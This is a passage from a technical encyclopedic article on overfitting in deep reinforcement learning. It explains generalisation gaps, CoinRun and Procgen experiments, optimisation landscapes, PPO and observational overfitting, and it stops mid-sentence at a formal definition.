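# Overfitting in deep reinforcement learning: misleading observations, generalisation gaps and optimisation landscapes

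## What it means for a reinforcement learning agent to overfit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. An agent overfits when it does well in the situations it trained on and noticeably worse in new situations of the same kind. For years researchers rarely measured overfitting, because they usually tested an agent in the same environments they had trained it in.

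### One game and its vocabulary

This section uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), to define its terms. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary and moving obstacles, and touching any of them kills the character. An episode, meaning one attempt at a level, ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The only reward is a fixed positive amount for reaching the coin.

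Each level is an environment, one instance of the task. Its latent state is whatever determines what happens next: the layout, and the positions and speeds of the character and the moving obstacles. The agent receives only an observation, here the picture on the screen, which mixes useful information with clouds, textures and colours that have no effect on the game. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions. The return is the total reward over an episode, so if the coin is worth 10, every episode returns either 10 or 0. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return.

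The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. The process is called "partially observable" when the agent receives observations instead of states.

### From one environment to a distribution of them

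The most common benchmarks in the field were Atari games and robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine, and researchers usually trained and evaluated agents on the same environment. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) explains why this is a problem. Nearly all research runs in simulators, which are finite, deterministic programs whose only noise comes from an initial random seed. An agent that gathers enough data under one fixed seed will have seen all the noise that seed can produce, and the paper calls memorisation "inevitable" at that point. The score then can't distinguish an agent that has memorised the button presses for one level from an agent that can play the game.

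The alternative, borrowed from the rest of machine learning, is to train an agent only on a finite sample of levels and then test it on fresh draws from the same distribution. A level generator turns a number, the seed, into a level, and the way seeds are drawn defines this environment distribution, in which some levels come up more often than others. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a collection of environments using the contextual Markov decision process, a model first formalised by Hallak and colleagues in 2015. A "context" stays constant through each episode and determines everything about the environment except which actions exist. In a platform game, the context is the seed. For a policy that recommends medical treatment, it is effectively the patient, since patients react differently to tests and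 drugs.

The test is usually zero-shot, meaning that the policy gets no further training on the new environments. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this from transfer learning and meta-reinforcement learning, which typically give the agent several episodes to adjust to the new setting. An earlier benchmark built on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games allowed a million time steps of fine-tuning at test time. A policy with memory may still adapt within a single zero-shot episode, since this doesn't change its parameters.

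### The generalisation gap

Write $R_c(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $c$, and let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the training environments. Then

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{c_i}(\pi), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\,[R_c(\pi)],$$

where the expectation runs over the whole environment distribution. The generalisation gap is $J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$. (Supervised learning has the same quantity with the order reversed, because there one minimises a loss.)

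Suppose the coin is worth 10 and there are four training levels. The agent always gets the coin on three of them and gets it nine times in ten on the fourth, so $J_{\text{train}} = (10+10+10+9)/4 = 9.75$. On new levels it succeeds six times in ten, so $J = 6$ and the gap is 3.75. Here is that policy beside three other invented ones:

| Policy | $J_{\text{train}}$ | $J$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent above | 9.75 | 6.0 | 3.75 |
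| The same agent, made worse on its training levels only | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| A steadier agent | 8.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Random button presses | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Random button presses rank best if agents are compared by the gap alone. The second row is arguably more misleading, because a change to the training method cut the gap by almost three quarters without collecting any more coins on new levels. Anyone who reports a gap therefore has to report both returns with it. Kirk and colleagues recommend return on the test environments as the main measure and the gap as an auxiliary one. They still find the gap useful because benchmark games rarely resemble the eventual application, and someone about to deploy an algorithm in a new setting may prefer the one whose performance drops least, even if its test return is somewhat lower.

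Estimates of $J$ also have sampling error, because $J$ can't be computed exactly. With a success rate of 0.6 and a coin worth 10, the return from a single attempt has a standard deviation of about 4.9. Averaging over 100 fresh levels with one attempt each gives a standard error of about 0.49, which is small enough to detect a gap of 3.75 but too large to detect a gap of 0.5 reliably. Cobbe and colleagues averaged over 10,000 episodes, which would reduce the standard error in this example to about 0.05.

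A test may be a poor measure of generalisation even when the gap is small and the test return is high. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compares language models trained on a benchmark's training split with models trained directly on its test split. The two perform almost equally well when trained with reinforcement learning, but differ greatly when trained with supervised fine-tuning. The paper concludes that "unseen" questions no longer suffice to measure generalisation in language models trained with reinforcement learning. This concerns how well a particular benchmark can distinguish between models, and it doesn't automatically apply to game levels.

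### Three kinds of test

What a drop in return means depends on how the test environments relate to the training ones, and Kirk and colleagues distinguish three cases.

If an agent is tested in the same environment it was trained in, the generalisation gap is zero by definition. The test measures how well training optimised the return, but it can't detect overfitting to that environment.

If the training and test levels are drawn independently from the same distribution, they differ only by chance. A policy chosen without reference to the training levels would have an expected gap of zero between training and test performance, so any systematic gap must come from fitting the particular training levels. This makes the comparison the clearest test of overfitting.

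The remaining case is a shifted distribution, in which the test environments are drawn from a different distribution than the training environments. The standard example is a robot trained in simulation and then used in the physical world. Shifts vary in degree, which Kirk and colleagues illustrate with friction and gravity. In their example, some training environments have friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and others have gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a new way. A test with friction at 0.2 is outside the training range, and Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard algorithm to cope with it.

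When the test levels come from a different distribution than the training levels, the drop in an agent's score can combine overfitting with the effect of the shift. If the agent that scores 9.75 on its training levels and 6 on new levels from the same distribution scores 4 on levels with lower gravity, then 3.75 of the drop is due to overfitting to the training set and 2 is due to the shift. Without the score of 6, we couldn't separate the two effects. Even a policy that had learned everything it could from the training distribution might still lose the 2 points.

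### What might cause the gap

Different failures can produce the same generalisation gap. The agent may rely on irrelevant features of the observation, such as a timer or the clouds, that happened to correlate with progress in the training levels. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) named this observational overfitting. In a deterministic game, the agent may learn a fixed sequence of actions and ignore the screen. It may fit the dynamics of its training set, such as a particular friction or body weight. It may also explore so narrowly during training that a new level puts it in situations it has never met, a problem that *Explore-Go* (2024) addresses. Finally, the learned value estimates (predictions of future return that many algorithms train alongside the policy) may be wrong outside the training levels, or may fit details of those levels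 and lead the policy to do the same.

Several of these can act in one agent at once. In a later set of slides, *Generalization Mysteries in Reinforcement Learning*, Song and colleagues asked why agents overfit even in simple grid worlds, which have hardly any scenery to overfit to. Their answer, which they marked as opinion, was "We don't know". *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a standard algorithm on simulated robots still scores high in its training environments and significantly lower in the test environments.

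### Why intuitions from supervised learning transfer imperfectly

Supervised learning fits a function to labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". In the textbook case, the examples are independent and the data set stays the same while the model changes.

A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data. If its character jumps too early at the first pit, the agent never reaches the second half of the level and learns nothing about it. Once the jump improves, the data change. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that the distribution of states shifts with the policy, and past data no longer match future data. Successive frames are also nearly identical, so the effective size of a long recording is smaller than its length suggests, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

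"More data" can therefore mean more time steps or more levels. The usual protocol for Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated games, trains an agent for 25 million time steps on 200 levels, an average of 125,000 steps per level. Doubling the steps would still leave the agent with only 200 levels sampled from the environment distribution. A simulator can supply endless steps from the same levels, but they add little of the variety the agent needs to handle a new one.

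Errors also compound over an episode, whereas a classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next. A good CoinRun agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. If every step carried an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake, the agent would survive 50 steps about 61% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. In real games many mistakes are harmless, but a mistake also tends to put the character somewhere the training episodes seldom went, where another mistake is more likely. So slightly worse individual decisions can produce a huge gap in return, or none. For the same reason, Song and colleagues warn that a policy's overconfidence in some of its decisions needn't imply poor return on new levels.

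### The optimisation landscape

A policy network has adjustable numbers called parameters. For a fixed set of training levels, each setting of the parameters has an average return. The optimisation landscape is the surface formed by plotting these returns as heights above the space of parameters. The gradient at a point is the direction of steepest ascent, and a gradient step moves the parameters a short way in that direction, or in the opposite direction when the objective is a loss. In reinforcement learning, the program usually has to estimate the gradient from sampled episodes, so each step is noisy.

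The gradient describes slope, while the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, describes curvature. Near a point $w$, a small change $\delta$ in the parameters changes the objective by approximately

$$g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

with $g$ the gradient and $H$ the Hessian. At the top of a hill or the bottom of a valley $g$ is zero and the curvature term is what remains. A solution is sharp if the objective changes quickly as the parameters move away from it, and flat if it changes slowly. The same solution can be sharp in some directions and flat in others. For a network of 600,000 parameters, the size of the smallest image-processing network in Song and colleagues' experiments, the full matrix has 360 billion entries. In practice one measures slices of the landscape, or the few largest curvatures.

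A two-parameter example shows that policies along a flat direction of the training loss can generalise differently. Suppose the correct jump at a pit has strength 2, and the policy computes the strength as $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Here $x_1$ encodes the distance to the pit in the same way in every level, while $x_2$ encodes the brightness of the sky, which varies between levels and is irrelevant to the jump. In the only training level, both equal 1. The squared error is then $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$, which is zero along the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. The Hessian has curvature 4 across this line and 0 along it, so the line is a flat direction.

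In a new level with a dark sky, $x_2 = -1$, the right jump is still 2, but the policy outputs $w_1 - w_2$. The solution $(2, 0)$ gives 2 and clears the pit, while $(1, 1)$ gives 0. The policy that generalises differs from the one that doesn't only along the direction in which the training objective is constant.

Gradient descent started from $(0, 0)$ raises both weights equally and stops at $(1, 1)$, the solution closest to the origin. This preference for small weights comes from the starting point and the update rule, so it is called implicit regularisation; explicit regularisation would add a penalty on large weights to the objective. A network's architecture can also cause implicit regularisation. The preference matters here because the policy is overparametrised, with more weights than it needs to fit the training set. Song and colleagues describe the general case for least squares, where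 having fewer samples than dimensions allows many perfect solutions and gradient descent from zero converges to the one with the smallest norm. They hope that such a preference steers policies away from solutions that fail elsewhere. It helps only partly in the two-weight example, where the policy with weights $(1, 1)$ does better than the one with $(0, 2)$ on the dark level but still falls into the pit.

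A second training level with a dark sky adds the requirement $w_1 - w_2 = 2$. This leaves $(2, 0)$ as the only perfect solution, and the average loss now has curvature 2 in every direction. Here the policy that generalises sits at the bottom of a bowl, while the one that overfits lies on a flat line. Flat solutions are commonly expected to generalise better, because a slight shift of the landscape between training and test raises their loss only slightly. This two-weight example doesn't disprove that for large networks, but a new level may reshape the landscape along the directions that looked flat.

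### Proximal policy optimisation

Most of the experiments on overfitting train their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* as a simple way to take large but safe gradient steps. The current policy plays for a while, and a learned value function helps estimate the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ of each action, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO then makes several passes over this batch, raising the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowering the others, before playing again with the updated policy. With $r_t$ the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, it maximises the average of $\min\big(r_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$, typically with $\epsilon = 0.2$. For an action that had probability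 0.5, the objective gains nothing from raising it beyond 0.6 if the action was good, or from lowering it below 0.4 if it was bad. This keeps the new policy near the one that collected the data. Over time the policy usually becomes less random and may get stuck in a local optimum, according to OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* guide. The objective contains no term for levels outside the training set. It also changes with every batch, so at any moment PPO is climbing a temporary substitute for the landscape of average return.

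## Tests on held-out game levels

Three studies from 2018 and 2019 measured the generalisation gap on a large scale in games with generated levels, varying how many levels an agent trained on.

### Mazes with real and random rewards

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) built a small maze game to test agents on held-out levels. Five objects lie on a grid. Two are worth 1 point each, two are worth −1 each, and the fifth is worth 0.1 and ends the episode, so the best possible return is 2.1. The agent loses 0.01 points whenever it bumps into a wall, and 1 point if it hasn't taken the fifth object within 200 steps. The simplest version is an empty 9 × 9 room, and harder versions add scattered blocks or winding tunnels on a 13 × 13 grid. The agent's input has one layer for the walls, one for each object and one for its own position, rather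 than a drawn picture with scenery.

The agents learned with A3C, an older relative of PPO in which several copies of the agent play in parallel. One extra copy played only held-out levels and wasn't used for learning, so the experimenters could compare scores on training and held-out levels throughout training. The table shows results in the empty room for agents with a convolutional network, the usual type for images. Each figure is the average of the three best of 20 runs, ranked by training return.

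| Training levels | Training return | Held-out return | Gap | Training return, random rewards | Held-out return after random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With ordinary rewards, all four groups of agents played their training levels perfectly, so their training scores did not show that agents trained on 10 levels played new mazes badly while those trained on 10,000 played them well. The tunnel mazes were harder, and training and test scores came close there only with more than 1,000 training levels.

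For the last two columns, Zhang and colleagues flipped a fair coin for each object in each training level and reversed the object's reward on heads. These rewards stayed the same each time the level was repeated, while the held-out levels kept the ordinary rewards. The agent's input doesn't show whether an object is good or bad in a particular level, so to score well the agent has to recognise the level from its layout and remember what its objects are worth. With 1,000 training levels, the agents did this almost perfectly, which meant remembering most of about 5,000 coin flips. With 10,000 levels, their training return fell to 1.2, and a larger network reached 1.6. By design, the agents could not learn to play the held-out levels well, because the training rewards carried no information about which objects are normally good.

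The network therefore had enough capacity to memorise 1,000 ordinary levels too, but when trained with ordinary rewards it scored 2.0 on new ones. So the ability to memorise a training set doesn't determine whether an agent will generalise. The type of network also mattered. A multilayer perceptron, which has no built-in tendency to treat an object the same way wherever it lies, also scored 2.1 on 100 ordinary training levels, but it scored only 0.9 on held-out ones, compared with 1.2 for the convolutional network. A larger convolutional network scored 1.6 on 10,000 random training levels, compared with the perceptron's 1.3, so it memorised them better. It still generalised better from 100 ordinary levels, scoring 1.4 to the perceptron's 0.9. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a match between network and task. In the ordinary game an object's value doesn't depend on its position, and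 a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere.

The same study tested a shortcut that many researchers had relied on instead of held-out levels. They added randomness to the training game at test time, expecting an agent that had memorised its button presses to fail. They had good reason to do this, because a little randomness defeats Brute, an algorithm that searches for a strong fixed sequence of actions without looking at the screen. Brute had at one point beaten the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. One common form of randomness is "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Another is to start the agent from a random position.

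Sticky actions and random starts did not reliably expose the overfitted maze agents. Agents that failed on held-out levels still scored highly on their training levels under either or both. At every degree of stickiness, agents trained on 10 levels looked much like agents trained on 10,000. Recordings of individual episodes suggest why, although Zhang and colleagues picked them by hand. A sticky action moves the agent one square off its route, and the network steers it back. In an unseen maze, however, one of the 10-level agents took the nearest object and then wandered around its starting corner until time ran out. Its memorised behaviour worked like a lookup table with some tolerance for error, so small disturbances didn't break it. Zhang and colleagues recommend separate training and test levels even for games that are already noisy.

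### CoinRun's curve

Cobbe and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on CoinRun, with more training-set sizes. They trained PPO agents for 256 million time steps on between 100 and 16,000 levels, plus one agent that played a new level in every episode, about two million in all. They repeated everything five times with fresh training sets. They also compared Nature-CNN, a three-layer convolutional network from earlier work on Atari, with IMPALA-CNN, a deeper one. The figures below are percentages of levels solved, with gaps computed before rounding.

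| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, held-out | Gap | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
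| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.9 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

With 100 training levels, the two networks generalise equally badly. With 4,000, the deeper network has nearly closed its generalisation gap, while the shallower one still loses 12 points on held-out levels. The number of levels needed to generalise in CoinRun therefore depends on both the game and the agent. Other choices also affect this number. Cobbe and colleagues narrowed the gap at 500 levels with standard regularisation methods, and Song and colleagues later tried networks designed for the ImageNet photograph collection.

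As the number of training levels rises from 100 to 8,000, Nature-CNN's generalisation gap shrinks by almost 28 points, but only 17 of those come from better play on new levels. The other 10 or 11 come from worse play on the training levels. IMPALA-CNN's score on its training levels falls by only about a point over the same range, so nearly all of the reduction in its gap comes from better play on new levels.

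All these agents trained for the same number of time steps, so an agent with 100 levels averaged 2.56 million steps on each, while an agent with 16,000 levels averaged 16,000. The second agent practised far less on each level but still did much better on new ones, so too little training is unlikely to explain the gap.

Two other games in the same paper gave quite different curves. CoinRun-Platforms scatters several coins over larger levels, so the agent has to explore and sometimes turn back. RandomMazes puts the agent in a square labyrinth up to 25 cells wide, where it sees only the 9 × 9 patch around itself. Both agents used IMPALA-CNN with an added memory component.

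One can compare the games by the smallest training set in each experiment at which held-out return came within 5% of training return. The 5% cut-off is arbitrary, and the true crossing point lies between the last two columns.

| Game | Network | Still more than 5% apart | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-room maze | Convolutional | 100 | 1,000 |
| CoinRun | IMPALA-CNN | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| CoinRun | Nature-CNN | 8,000 | 12,000 |
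| CoinRun-Platforms | IMPALA-CNN with memory | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| RandomMazes | IMPALA-CNN with memory | 32,000 | 64,000 |

The games that need the fewest and the most levels are both mazes. In one, the agent sees the whole of an empty room, while in the other it navigates a labyrinth and sees only a small part of it at a time. A loose label such as "maze game" is therefore a poor guide to how many levels an agent will need.

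More training levels can also raise returns after the generalisation gap has nearly closed. On CoinRun-Platforms, an agent trained on 6,400 levels earned 11.7 in training and 11.4 on new levels, while one trained on unlimited levels earned 16.0 and 15.9. Training return first fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose. The rise is odd because, in supervised learning, a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute it to an implicit curriculum, in which a varied enough set of levels includes some that are easy enough to teach skills the agent can then use on harder ones.

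### Procgen's sixteen games

To find out how general these patterns were, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, released Procgen. This suite of sixteen games, including CoinRun, uses the same 15 actions and 64 × 64 pixel images throughout. In miner, a robot digs through dirt for diamonds, avoids falling boulders and then heads for the exit. In heist, the character must find coloured keys in a maze and open a series of locks to reach a gem.

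Each game has two difficulty settings. For the hard setting, the paper recommends 500 training levels, and its own agents trained for 200 million steps, which took about 24 hours of GPU time per game. The easy setting uses 200 levels and 25 million steps, and takes about three hours. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this shorter protocol as common practice.

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels to measure how many levels the games require. In almost every game, the agents overfitted strongly to small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. OpenAI's announcement of the suite, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), reports that agents needed 500 to 1,000 levels in every game before they began to generalise. The paper plots a curve for each game but doesn't tabulate the results, so these two figures, both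 from the hard setting, are the best summary of the whole suite. The easy protocol uses 200 training levels, fewer than any game needed in the hard setting, so an agent trained that way should be expected to show a gap.

Some Procgen games had small gaps because the agents played poorly on training and test levels alike. Larger networks improved performance on both sets of levels. When Cobbe and colleagues widened IMPALA-CNN by factors of two and four, it learned faster and generalised better, whereas the small Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train.

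The experimenters also recreated the conditions of an ordinary Atari benchmark. The agent played the levels in a fixed order, advancing when it succeeded and returning to the first level when it failed. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order at test time showed that it had learned almost nothing about levels in general. A researcher watching only the training curve would have concluded that it was learning the game.

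Too little variety can even stop an agent from learning the levels it trains on. For eight of the games, Cobbe and colleagues picked a single difficult level on which a random player would almost never find a reward. PPO's average score was 0 on each after 200 million steps. A larger training set includes easier levels, where the agent can find rewards and begin to learn.

The results above are for agents from 2018 and 2019. Researchers were still using Procgen in 2025 and 2026, and standard PPO still showed the gap. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained agents on the usual 200 easy levels for 25 million steps in three of the games. They averaged 30.0 on training levels and 27.9 on new ones in starpilot, a shooting game, 26.9 and 21.0 in fruitbot, where a robot collects fruit, and 6.9 and 3.0 in heist. Keshari didn't test newer methods such as Impoola,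 a modified IMPALA network from 2025, so these results show how the common baseline performs, not the best achievable performance.

### What a random player scores

A generalisation gap is hard to interpret without knowing the score from random play. Keshari, an independent researcher whose preprint appeared in September 2026, measured this with a program that pressed buttons uniformly at random on the same levels. The main experiment covered eight games and trained for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual number. Each game had six training runs, three for each of two network designs.

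The table gives average returns. "Sampled" means the agent drew each action from its policy's probabilities. "Most probable" means the same trained agent always took the action with the highest probability.

| Game | Random, new levels | Sampled, training levels | Sampled, new levels | Sampled gap | Most probable, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starpilot | 1.67 | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 | 17.89 |
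| fruitbot | −2.66 | 24.10 | 22.89 | 1.22 | 25.79 |
| bigfish | 0.84 | 4.40 | 2.82 | 1.58 | 3.19 |
| coinrun | 3.28 | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.02 | 3.57 |
| miner | 1.17 | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 | 0.60 |
| dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.69 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| bossfight | 0.09 | 1.70 | 1.36 | 0.34 | 2.28 |
| heist | 3.15 | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 | 0.45 |

Miner and heist have practically the same generalisation gap. On new levels, the miner agents earn five times as much as random play, so they learned a good deal that carries over, even though their return is lower than on the training levels. The heist agents earn slightly less than random play on new levels and show no sign of having learned anything that carries over.

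The coinrun row is a different trap. A gap of 0.02 looks like excellent generalisation, and it seems to contradict the earlier CoinRun curve, where agents with 100 or 500 levels lost between 19 and 33 percentage points. But the coin is worth 10, so Keshari's agents were solving only about 57% of their training levels, against 98% or more in the earlier experiment. They hadn't learned their training levels well enough to overfit to them. (The Procgen version of the game is also harder, because the picture no longer displays the character's velocity.)

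Agents score either 0 or 10 on each Heist level, so their average return implies that they solved about 29% of new levels, compared with about 32% for the random player. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in return runs from −0.86 to 0.31. This is consistent with chance-level performance, but also with a slight advantage or disadvantage, so Keshari does not claim that the two are equal.

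Keshari then ran heist for 25 million steps. Return on the training levels rose to 6.94, about twice what the random player earned there, while return on new levels was 3.00, still indistinguishable from chance. The gap grew from 1.54 to 3.94 with no measurable change in performance on new levels. One can't attribute the larger gap to longer training alone, because Keshari also increased the number of games played in parallel from 16 to 256. The longer run therefore had three times the data but only 381 rounds of updates, compared with 1,953 in the shorter one. The original experiments give some support for the near-chance result on new levels. Keshari reads the 2019 paper's curve for easy heist as ending near 2 on held-out levels, which is also close to what random play earns.

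### Which policy the test measures

The last column of Keshari's table comes from the same trained networks as the "sampled" columns. In miner, changing only how the agent picks an action lowered its return on new levels from 5.93 to 0.60, about half the return of random play, and the return fell in all six runs. Returns also fell in heist and coinrun but rose in all six fruitbot runs, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

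An agent that always takes the action it rates highest can do worse because it gets stuck repeating the same moves. Suppose it stands in a corridor and slightly prefers to go left, with probability 0.35 against 0.30 for right, but one square further left it slightly prefers to go right. It will step back and forth between the two squares until time runs out, since the game is deterministic and the agent has no memory. An agent that samples from its action probabilities will sooner or later leave the corridor. Keshari considers this sort of repetition a plausible explanation for the worse performance, but the experiments don't isolate its effect.

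Another possible explanation is that several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing in a given game. In miner, for example, three different actions all move the robot left. If each of those has probability 0.15 and "up" has 0.20, the agent goes left 45% of the time when it samples, but goes up when it picks the most probable action. Keshari tested this explanation by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the largest. Scores in miner and heist stayed below random play, which counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the method didn't merge actions that are equivalent only in certain situations.

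There are good reasons to sample an agent's actions during testing, even though this can make a poor agent look better. PPO trains the policy as a set of probabilities, so sampling tests the agent as it was trained. Some randomness may also be the best behaviour on an unfamiliar level where the agent can't tell which route is right. Keshari cites 2023 work by Zisselman and colleagues that improved Procgen scores on new levels by having agents explore during the test.

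To see which rule researchers had been using to choose actions, Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven of them tested agents on held-out levels. All eleven sampled actions when testing policy-gradient agents such as PPO, and in nine of those the test code did so by default, without an explicit choice. Six of the eleven also reported a running average collected during training, which mixes the scores of several successive versions of the policy. The projects treated training and test levels alike, so their generalisation gaps are still fair comparisons, and Keshari doesn't claim that the published results are wrong. However, a later researcher who tests the same network with the most probable action could get a very different result and might not know why.

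These findings come from weak agents, which averaged 0.19 on new levels after 8 million steps. That score is on Procgen's normalised scale, where 1 is roughly the best achievable return and 0 is the return of an agent trained without being able to see the screen. Keshari's small number of parallel games and lack of reward scaling probably contributed to the low score. The choice of rule matters most when a policy gives similar probabilities to several actions. In starpilot, where the agents' policies favoured single actions most strongly, the two rules gave nearly the same result, and the same may be true of well-trained agents in other games.

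Six runs per game were also too few to settle some comparisons. Bigfish and bossfight agents scored above random play in every run, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for testing eight games at once. Whether a difference was significant could also depend on which test levels were drawn. When Keshari compared the two networks on heist after 25 million steps, the p-value for their difference on new levels ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across three random draws of levels. The preprint covers half of Procgen's games, using only the easy setting and PPO. Keshari wrote the analysis plan after seeing a first round of results.

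Beating random play is a low bar, since an agent can do it without seeing the game. On easy coinrun, an agent trained with a blank screen gets the coin about half the time, presumably because running right and jumping is often enough. Its return is 5, compared with 3.28 for random play. Keshari's coinrun agents score 5.72, which is clearly better than random play but not much better than the blank-screen agent. The random baseline is still useful, however strong the agents were, because it takes only minutes to measure and nobody could have told the miner result from the heist result without it.

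### From a gap to its cause

The level-count curves show that agents overfit to their training levels and that the generalisation gap shrinks as the number of training levels grows. They are much less informative about what the agents overfit to, because new levels differ from the training levels in many ways at once. In Procgen, the generator varies the backgrounds, the look of the objects and the layout, and in many games also where and when enemies appear. If an agent scores 1.5 points lower on new levels, any of these changes could be responsible.

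Distracting backgrounds can't explain every generalisation gap. Agents overfitted in Zhang and colleagues' maze game, which has no scenery. RandomMazes is also visually plain, yet it needed more levels than any other game in the comparison above, and Cobbe and colleagues saw similar overfitting there with smaller, simpler images. Backgrounds could still explain much of the gap in CoinRun, since RandomMazes has a difficulty of its own, which is that the agent sees only part of the maze and has to remember the rest.

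A small generalisation gap can also hide a problem. CoinRun's coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned to seek the coin and one that has learned to run right will score the same on held-out levels. Only a level with the coin somewhere else could distinguish them. Finding out what an agent relies on requires a different experiment, which changes one feature, such as the background, and keeps the layout and rules the same.

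## Experiments that change only what the agent sees

Song and colleagues designed experiments in which a new level changes the observation but not the underlying task. They got the idea from an agent that played *Sonic the Hedgehog*.

### The timer in Sonic

The Sonic games are side-scrollers, in which the scenery slides backward as the character runs forward. In Gym Retro, a benchmark that adapts these games for reinforcement learning, the agent earns reward for moving further along the level. Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels until they reached a reward of 5,000, then tested the fixed policies on 11 unseen levels, from several starting positions in each.

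The researchers drew saliency maps to find out what the agents responded to. A saliency map colours each part of a picture by how strongly it influences the network's output. They used a method that Greydanus and colleagues published in 2018, which blurs one small patch at a time and measures how much the output changes. The Sonic maps highlighted the timer in the top left corner, along with clouds and background textures.

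Such a map can show that the output depends on a region, but not whether this dependence hurts the agent on new levels. Testing that requires changing what the agent sees, which Song and colleagues did in two ways. They trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, the part of the screen that contains the timer, and it still reached 5,000 on the training levels. They also trained agents on the normal picture with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. This raised average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for NatureCNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA. The workshop version of the study reports a spread of 40 for each figure, so the gains of 89 and 120 are probably not due to chance.

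Because the game is deterministic, the agent can memorise which buttons to press at which times, such as jumping at 12 seconds. This may fail on a new level, where there may be no pit at 12 seconds. The agent can use clouds in the same way, since their position on the screen shows how far the character has run. It's less clear how the agent could use the timer to tell which of the 47 levels it is on. The points and rings on the scoreboard may also have helped, and the study uses "scoreboard" and "timer" almost interchangeably.

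The timer was only a small part of the problem. With the scoreboard hidden, the better network still earned only 1,250 on new levels, against 5,000 in training. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the test episodes began from several positions, but most of the shortfall clearly remained. The clouds or the new layouts may have caused the rest, but Sonic's levels differ in too many ways to tell.

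The link between the timer and progress also depends on the agent's own behaviour. A reading of twelve seconds shows that the agent is at the pit only if it has run its usual route. Suau (2025) studies such correlations in *Breaking Habits* under the name "policy confounding". He argues that the advantage, which PPO uses to judge actions, weakens these correlations because it gives less weight to actions the current policy already favours. In his experiments, using the advantage improved performance away from the agent's usual trajectories. This protection must be partial, because the PPO agents in the experiments below still overfit.

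### The same task behind different observations

In later slides, Song and colleagues proposed a standard for understanding a cause of overfitting: one should be able to enlarge or shrink the generalisation gap by editing one specific part of the task. Their own construction does this for observations. It starts from a single Markov decision process, with fixed states, actions, rewards and dynamics, and gives each level $\theta$ its own observation function:

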